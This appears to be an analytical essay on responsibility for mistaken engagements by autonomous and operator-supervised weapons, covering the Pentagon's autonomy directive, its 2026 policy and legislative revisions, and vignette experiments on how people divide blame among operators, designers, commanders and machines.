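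A radar-hunting munition like Harpy, by contrast, needs both senior reviews even though it attacks only equipment, because it circles over enemy territory and chooses its own targets, which is not local defence. Giving it a radio link and a supervisor would not change this. The reviewers would have to consider the risk to a hospital beside a radar and what happens when the munition's hour in the air runs out. Without a link, it could not receive more input from an operator, so it would have to end the engagement by itself.

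Just Security's "natural reading" of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It found no reports of such deployments, but also no official statement ruling them out. The text is more permissive than that reading suggests, and the United States could field a weapon like the Harpy if the required officials approved it. Michael Horowitz, who ran the policy office responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) when the Pentagon published it that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

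### Who answers for what

The directive can also be read as a list of people with role responsibility. This table applies it to the supervised battery that shoots down a stray airliner. The last column gives examples of what an investigator might find.

| Who | Main duty | Possible failing |
|---|---|---|
| Military department that develops the weapon | Design usable controls, minimize failures, test the weapon and certify that operators are trained | The display hid the software's doubts about the track |
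| Operational test office | Set realistic test standards and evaluate the weapons it oversees | No test included civilian air traffic |
| Senior reviewers, unless the weapon is exempt | Verify that people can exercise appropriate judgment | They accepted a veto that nobody could use in time |
| Combatant commander | Use the weapon in line with its design, testing, training and approval | The battery guarded a busy air route, although testers had approved it for empty desert |
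| Activator and supervisor | Act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement | The supervisor ignored a clear camera image |

Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must also make sure nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that exceeds its exemption without specific approval. If a commander had the base-defence gun set to fire at people, responsibility for skipping the review would begin with the commander, even if a sergeant changed the setting.

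The table has no row for the manufacturer because the directive binds only organizations within the Defense Department. A company has to meet these standards if its contract requires it, but the military department that orders the weapon is responsible for getting a good design. This is sensible in one respect, because the department, unlike the sergeant who has to use the weapon, can refuse to buy one with a confusing display.

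On paper, this arrangement works against a moral crumple zone. The directive's definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, alongside software faults and jamming, so designers and testers are supposed to anticipate a supervisor's predictable mistakes. The directive also gives the military departments much more detailed duties than the people at the console, who mainly have to use "appropriate care". A supervisor accused of missing an error could point to the requirement for clear feedback and ask whether the display had met it. That defence depends on a thorough inquiry, because investigators may need months to find out why an interface passed its tests.

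### The exemption for local defence

The exemption for supervised local defence is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the senior review, because it covers the attacks that leave a supervisor the least time to veto them. No under secretary has to verify that the operators of these weapons can exercise appropriate judgment, yet a slower weapon that attacks radars must go through the review twice, even if its supervisor has several minutes to call it off.

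The directive does not explain the exemption, but there are good reasons for it. Armed forces have used these guns and missiles for decades. The weapons are meant mostly to hit rockets and missiles, and they work close to the base or ship they protect, where commanders can learn the local air routes and keep friendly aircraft away. If the weapon does not fire, people may die within seconds. A supervisor can also limit repeated errors.

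These reasons are stronger for Phalanx than for whatever replaces it. The exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, not how long they have used it. A new battery that classifies tracks with an untried neural network could qualify as easily as a gun that has been at sea for forty years. Even long experience offers limited reassurance. Crews had used Patriot in combat twelve years before the shootdowns of 2003, and its automatic mode against ballistic missiles fits the exemption well.

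The limit to materiel also protects people less than it seems to, because it restricts only what the weapon is supposed to attack. In the airliner example, the weapon classified the aircraft as materiel, and forty people aboard died.

An exempt weapon still has to meet the ordinary requirements for testing, training, usable controls and legal review. Pentagon guidance must also require officials to document why they think a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The working group can advise them, but only if the organization responsible for the weapon asks. After an accident, investigators should therefore be able to find a document explaining the exemption, but there may be no senior official who personally accepted that the supervisor would have only two seconds.

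The Pentagon could keep the exemption and close most of this gap by requiring a test, and a senior official's signature on the result, before it fields a supervised weapon. Testers would measure how long supervisors have to stop a wrong engagement and how often they manage it. This would not delay the defence of a base already under fire. Commanders would also learn how much they could reasonably expect of the soldier at the console.

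### "Before unacceptable levels of damage occur"

The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails. It does not specify how much damage is unacceptable or how often the operator has to succeed.

Suppose supervisors in a test face 20 mistaken engagements. They stop 3 before launch and stop the other 17 after the battery has fired one interceptor. They pass all 20 if the standard is preventing a long series of errors, but fail 17 if it is saving an airliner, because the first interceptor is enough to kill everyone aboard.

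If the stricter reading is correct, a weapon that its operator cannot stop in time is not operator-supervised, so it would lose the exemption and the officials buying it would need the senior review. The same would apply to the active protection systems on tanks, which fire too fast for anyone to veto a shot, so the armed forces have a reason to prefer the looser reading. The directive openly accepts some risk, since it defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission.

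The directive also creates no liability. It sets no penalties and gives victims' families no right to sue. A breach might help show that someone neglected a duty, but a prosecutor would need another rule, such as the article on dereliction, to bring a charge. The Pentagon can also amend the directive without Congress's approval. Compliance is also a problem. In October 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a congressional watchdog's report on weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials acknowledged that these projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines.

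### From the 2012 text to the 2026 rewrite

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version uses only "operator", but this changes little because its glossary defines an operator as a person. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, mainly by adding ethical principles for AI, the flow chart and the working group. Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change".

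A larger change may be under way. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had acted against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to remove contract safeguards against the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls the Pentagon's actions coercive and unprecedented.

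The deadline passed on 3 September. There was no sign of a published replacement by early December, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force, though the Pentagon could have finished a new version without releasing it.

The memorandum gives few clues about how a new text would divide responsibility. It requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. Switching off a battery after its first mistake would count as corrective action, so this requirement is weaker than a veto over each shot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* interprets the memorandum as placing accountability at every level of command, but the relevant clause holds commanders accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not for mistaken engagements.

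CSIS wants the new directive to treat software that selects targets and commands other weapons as an autonomous weapon itself. This would close a loophole for software that sends drones to attack without human approval. But if the software listed a hundred targets and an officer accepted each one after a few seconds, the weapons that attacked them could still count as semi-autonomous, because an operator had selected the targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's draft of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. That extension might cover targets approved in this way.

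The version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June is more detailed. Liang reports that it would write the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by amending its own policy. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene and a fail-safe for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. These conditions, read literally, would be hard for a weapon like Harpy to meet, although the committee generally supports the use of autonomous weapons.

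The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Army had kept one in 2003 and units had read it, the warning about false tracks in Jordan might have reached Kuwait. The bill would rely heavily on the operational test office to ensure that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The requirements Liang describes set no minimum time for a veto, so a designer might meet them with a stop button that usually works too late.

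By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only been through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a text.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which could change who holds the duties in the directive. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon intends to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new unified combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

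Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of a service such as the Army or Navy. The directive mostly separates the departments that develop weapons and certify their operators from the combatant commanders who use them, though Special Operations Command already does both jobs. If the new command did both too, the same general could be certifying that supervisors were ready while needing them on duty that week.

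## Whom people blame: experiments on the three configurations

The Pentagon's directive gives duties to designers, testers and commanders, but people who hear about a mistaken engagement may still blame the operator. Psychologists mostly study this with vignettes, short stories about an accident written in several versions. Each participant usually reads one version, chosen at random, and rates how responsible each party is. If the average ratings differ between versions by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the detail they changed.

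### A nurse in, on and out of the loop

The most direct test of the three configurations is set in a hospital. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymized abstract for a 2026 conference, describes an experiment in which 260 people read about triage software that misclassifies a patient, who then dies a preventable death. In one version a nurse must authorize the software's decisions, in another the nurse intervenes only when necessary, and in the third the hospital has in effect given up control once the software is running. Participants rated the software, the nurse, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

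Ratings of the nurse were very similar whether the nurse approved or supervised, but they differed by more than 1.39 standard deviations when the nurse was out of the loop. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average rating in one group above about 92 per cent of the ratings in the other. We would expect this if people largely excuse a nurse who has no part in the decision. Ratings of the IT staff and the board followed the same pattern with smaller gaps (more than 0.73 standard deviations), while ratings of the software hardly changed.

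These participants apparently cared whether a human could step in, but cared very little whether the software needed that human's consent. If people judge weapons in the same way, they will blame a supervisor about as much as an approver, even when the supervisor had much less influence on the shot. The experiment does not show that they would, because a nurse may have minutes to look at a patient, and the abstract mentions no time limit. With about 87 people reading each version, the experiment also had a good chance of detecting a difference between approval and supervision only if it was roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller one.

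A second experiment, with 520 people, combined the three configurations with good or poor design. A well-designed system met two conditions proposed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It responded reliably to the reasons that the people in charge would consider decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities, limits and likely effects. The quality of the design changed the ratings of the IT staff and the board, but not those of the nurse.

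The abstract describes the effect on the IT staff and the board as pronounced, but design accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in how people rated them. Evidence of bad design led people in this experiment to blame the designers more, but not to blame the nurse any less. Evidence of a confusing display might therefore not reduce the blame on a supervisor. The result fits only half of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the human took the blame but the people behind the system did not escape it.

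According to the abstract, further scenarios will follow, with 3,700 participants in all, but no full paper appears to have come out yet. Both experiments described in the abstract are medical.

### An override that nobody can use

Experiments on cars are closer to the problem of a veto that comes too late. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for a machine's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control, even when the human lacked the time or ability to do so.

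The American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control* describes a survey in which 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. The car had an override in only some versions. Participants who read about an override saw the human as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine the human preventing it. Both judgments were associated with more blame. Chockler and Halpern's measure also relies on imagining a different choice, but it works only if that choice was possible. When people picture someone grabbing the wheel, they seem to do so without considering whether there was time.

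Arnestad and colleagues also found that people want a manual mode even if the machine is more efficient without one and the mode costs extra. If voters have the same preference about weapons, they might insist on a human supervisor with a stop button, feel reassured, and then blame that supervisor for an engagement the button could not have stopped.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time. It then reached a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying full attention, had chosen to do something else (looking for a podcast, reading the news) or had been distracted by a wandering mind.

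Participants understood that distraction made it harder for the driver to take over, but they still held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones on a 100-point scale. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no clear difference. In every version, participants blamed the driver most. In the study's statistical model, the car was rated 65 points below the driver and the manufacturer 56 points below. People who mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings in their comments tended to blame the driver less. This result is more encouraging for supervisors than that of the hospital experiment.

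There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to a weapon's supervisor. First, a driver who reads the news has chosen to be less able to respond, so some of the blame may be for that choice, whereas a supervisor usually runs out of time because the target is fast. Second, Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility in all its legal, causal, moral and role-related meanings, so someone who gave the driver 80 points may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job.

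When a supervised weapon hits the wrong target, both the machine and the human often appear to have made a mistake, the machine by misidentifying the target and the human by letting it fire. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied this combination in cars under shared control in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. If only one of the two drivers made an error that killed a pedestrian, people blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. If both erred, people blamed the human more. But a driver can look through the windscreen, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 had a screen that repeated the weapon's error. People who knew this might not count the crew's inaction as a second mistake.

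### Soldiers, drones and robot pilots

People judge operators more leniently in military vignettes. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) report three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied how much of the work the machine did and asked respondents how much blame a drone operator deserved for a mistake that killed civilians. The more autonomous the machine was, the less respondents blamed the operator and the less they trusted the operator as a person, although their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

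*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) reports a similar pattern for ground combat. People blamed soldiers who personally caused harm more than soldiers who had handed their duties to a robot. When the human was less involved, or did not know about the programming that led to the harm, people shifted blame to other parties.

These results are compatible with those for cars. People may blame an operator less as the machine takes over more of the work, and still blame an operator with a useless override more than one with no override. Zwald and colleagues found a decline in blame over the whole range from human to machine control, which does not establish that people blame a supervisor less than an approver. In the hospital experiment, blame dropped only when the human was out of the loop.

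Kneer and Christen tested how blame changes when no human is at the controls. In their experiment, described in a 2023 draft, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read a version of Sparrow's story about the bombing of surrendering soldiers. In this version, a general had sent the aircraft to attack a metal factory. Half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the others read that it was an AI system called EMEX2. Everyone rated the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

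Readers thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Overall, their average rating of the AI's moral responsibility was still above the middle of the scale. They also held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human pilot, by 0.65 standard deviations on average.

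The average rating for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, which fits Danaher's view that people want to punish somebody for a serious harm. In the AI version, some of the blame moved from the pilot to the general who had sent the aircraft. That seems reasonable, because the general is the nearest equivalent of an activator. The machine still received some of the blame, though nobody can punish it. The general who sent the AI also got a lower rating than Woods did for dropping the bomb himself, so a commander could gain by sending a machine to do something that might turn out badly.

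The story has no supervisor, and the bombing is a deliberate crime, so people might divide blame differently over a misidentified airliner. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases, some of them military, in which a human and a machine act independently of each other. Across three studies with 628 people, blame depended on who had broken a rule, regardless of whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

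If that finding extends to supervision, blame will depend largely on which rule people think applies. People who believe a supervisor must stop every wrong engagement will see a broken rule after any accident, while those who think the duty covers only errors the supervisor could have seen will see one only if the error was visible. Armed forces can influence which rule people apply by how they write the supervisor's job description and how they explain it after an accident.

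### Blame for using the veto

Supervisors can also attract blame by stopping an attack that others wanted. *AI in the Sky*, a 2017 paper by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, borrows a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, and then a child enters the blast area. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

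The first of the paper's three studies had 720 participants. Most accepted either decision, but the objections to the human were the opposite of the objections to the machines.

| Decision | Called it morally wrong when a human pilot made it | Called it morally wrong when a drone or AI made it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the strike | 26% | 20% |
| Launch the missile | 15% | 28% |

The differences are modest, but a second study, with 549 people, found the same asymmetry in blame. About 80 per cent or more wanted each agent, human or machine, to launch the strike, so different expectations of humans and machines do not explain the asymmetry. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, which gives the pilot a better excuse for carrying out an approved strike than for cancelling it.

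To test this explanation, the third study (556 people) gave some pilots explicit authority to decide. On a 100-point scale, participants blamed pilots without this authority over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but pilots with it only 8.5 points more. The difference between these gaps fell slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so the result is promising but needs repeating. It suggests that clear authority to stop an attack may protect a supervisor from blame, as well as saving the time needed to ask permission.

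The comparison with machines is weaker than the one between pilots because the researchers excluded people who denied that a machine could make moral decisions. This removed 29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone. The researchers report that the exclusions did not alter the asymmetry, but the remaining participants are a poor guide to what the whole public thinks of autonomous drones.

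The pilot in the story had identified the terrorists correctly, and cancelling the strike left them free to attack. But a supervisor who vetoes a shot at a suspicious track does not yet know whether it is a rocket or a helicopter. If it was a rocket and soldiers die, people may react as they did to the pilot who cancelled. A supervisor who expects blame both for vetoing a shot at a rocket and for allowing one at a helicopter has a reason to hesitate, and hesitating lets the weapon fire.

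### How responsible the operator feels

All these participants judged somebody else, and operators may judge themselves differently. In the simulated drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and had known less about the situation. These feelings were reasonable, since the software had made most of the decision for them.

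Participants rated the developer about equally responsible in every group, so the responsibility that these operators no longer felt did not shift to the developer. The findings on the AI system are less clear. According to the paper's summary, its ratings did not change either, but the results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Participants generally held the AI and its developer equally responsible. The questionnaire did not ask about the company that ran the drones, so participants could not assign it any responsibility.

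Together with the research on manual modes, this suggests that operators and observers may disagree about who is responsible after an accident. An operator who had only a nominal choice may feel that the machine made the decision, while observers may see a person who could have refused. The comparison is indirect because one experiment restricted the choices in a simulation and the other described an override in a story. Douer and Meyer's pairs of students did judge the same events, one as operator and one as onlooker, but they rated contributions to a factory task, not blame for a death.

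The experiment also shows why an army might accept an operator who feels less responsible. People left with one action chose faster and made better decisions than those with more, because the software had removed the bad options. Those with two or four actions did no better than those with all six, so the only restriction that improved performance was also the one that made people feel less responsible. However, the software was always right until the last emergency. If it had sometimes removed the only good option, limiting people to one action would have been dangerous, and an operator who felt little responsibility might have had less reason to object.

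### Accountability and public support

People can think that a weapon makes responsibility harder to assign and still be willing to use it. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes a June 2022 survey of 999 American adults about an imaginary United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria. Participants chose between a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot selects the target, and an autonomous drone, which selects its own target. When given no further information, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone.

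One group learned that a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. Another group was also told that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful civilian deaths. This promise of accountability made no significant difference to which drone participants chose. Accuracy mattered much more. When the remote-controlled drone was somewhat more likely to hit civilians, the odds that a participant would choose the autonomous one were about ten times as high as when the risks were equal.

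In a second survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55 per cent said the same of moral responsibility, so the earlier participants may not have assumed that someone would answer for a mistake whichever drone was used. The beliefs reported in the second survey did not predict which drone respondents preferred. A government that fielded an accurate weapon without settling who was responsible for its errors might therefore face little public opposition until the first serious accident.

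These surveys measured support rather than blame, and their scenario may have made people more tolerant. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a later survey experiment in several countries, points out that earlier work relied almost entirely on American respondents and often used terrorist targets, which may raise approval. The same criticism applies to the story about the pilot and the child.

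### From a vignette to a court-martial

A vignette describes an accident in a paragraph or two, and readers have no reason to doubt the facts it gives. Real investigators spend much of their time finding out what the operator could see and when. Readers also know that someone died, so hindsight can affect their judgments. Vignettes are therefore best suited to showing how people assign blame once they agree on what happened.

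The way researchers ask the question can affect the answer. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) had people use a slider to divide responsibility between an employee and a teammate, who was either an AI or a second employee. Any responsibility they took from one went to the other. With separate ratings, as in the hospital experiment, people could blame the board more without blaming the nurse less. Neither method produces a legal finding. A military court has to decide whether an accused person neglected a duty, which a score such as 70 out of 100 doesn't establish.

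The participants are also unlike the people who decide real cases. Those in Malle and colleagues' first study earned 35 cents for a task of about three and a half minutes. Members of an American court-martial, by contrast, are service personnel who hear evidence, receive instructions on the law and deliberate together. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) comes somewhat closer to a real trial. Its mock jurors had to pass arithmetic and reading tests before allocating fault for harm involving generative AI. They considered the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system separately, deciding, for example, whether each had clearly contributed to the harm. But these were civil cases, and American courts are unlikely to hear a civil claim over a weapon used in combat.

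Evidence from people in the armed forces is scarce. Verdiesen (2017), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, surveyed 239 military and civilian staff of the Dutch defence ministry. They attributed more agency, such as thought and the ability to set goals, to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator, although Verdiesen had expected them to see the weapon as just another tool. They trusted the human-operated drone more but considered the actions of both equally fair. The sample was a small part of the ministry, and the main findings are about trust and agency, so they do not establish how an air defence crew would judge a colleague who missed a chance to veto an attack.

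The real inquiries are a reason to be cautious about the vignette results. The Army announced no punishment after either Patriot shootdown in 2003, although people who blame the driver of a self-driving car might be expected to blame a Patriot operator too. Public blame, through anger in the press or among the families of the dead, may affect a commander's decision about whether to relieve an officer more than it affects a criminal verdict.

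None of these experiments varied how long a person had to use a veto. Faas and colleagues gave everyone up to seven seconds. Beckers and colleagues varied the driver's distraction, but the car always demanded an immediate takeover. Arnestad and colleagues come closest, because their finding extends to people who had no time to act, but they compared having an override with not having one. It remains unknown whether people would blame a supervisor less if the supervisor had half a second to act instead of a minute.

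An experiment could test this with the story of the airliner and the base-defence battery. Readers would be told that the person at the console had half a second, ten seconds or a minute, and that this person was either an approver or a supervisor. If the supervisor's blame ratings stayed high at half a second, this would be strong evidence that a nominal veto attracts blame. If they fell steeply, people would be taking time into account when told about it, and the main danger would be reports that leave it out. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two of the six versions, the researchers would need about 175 readers for each, or 1,050 in all, roughly as many as took part in the second survey about drones in Nigeria.
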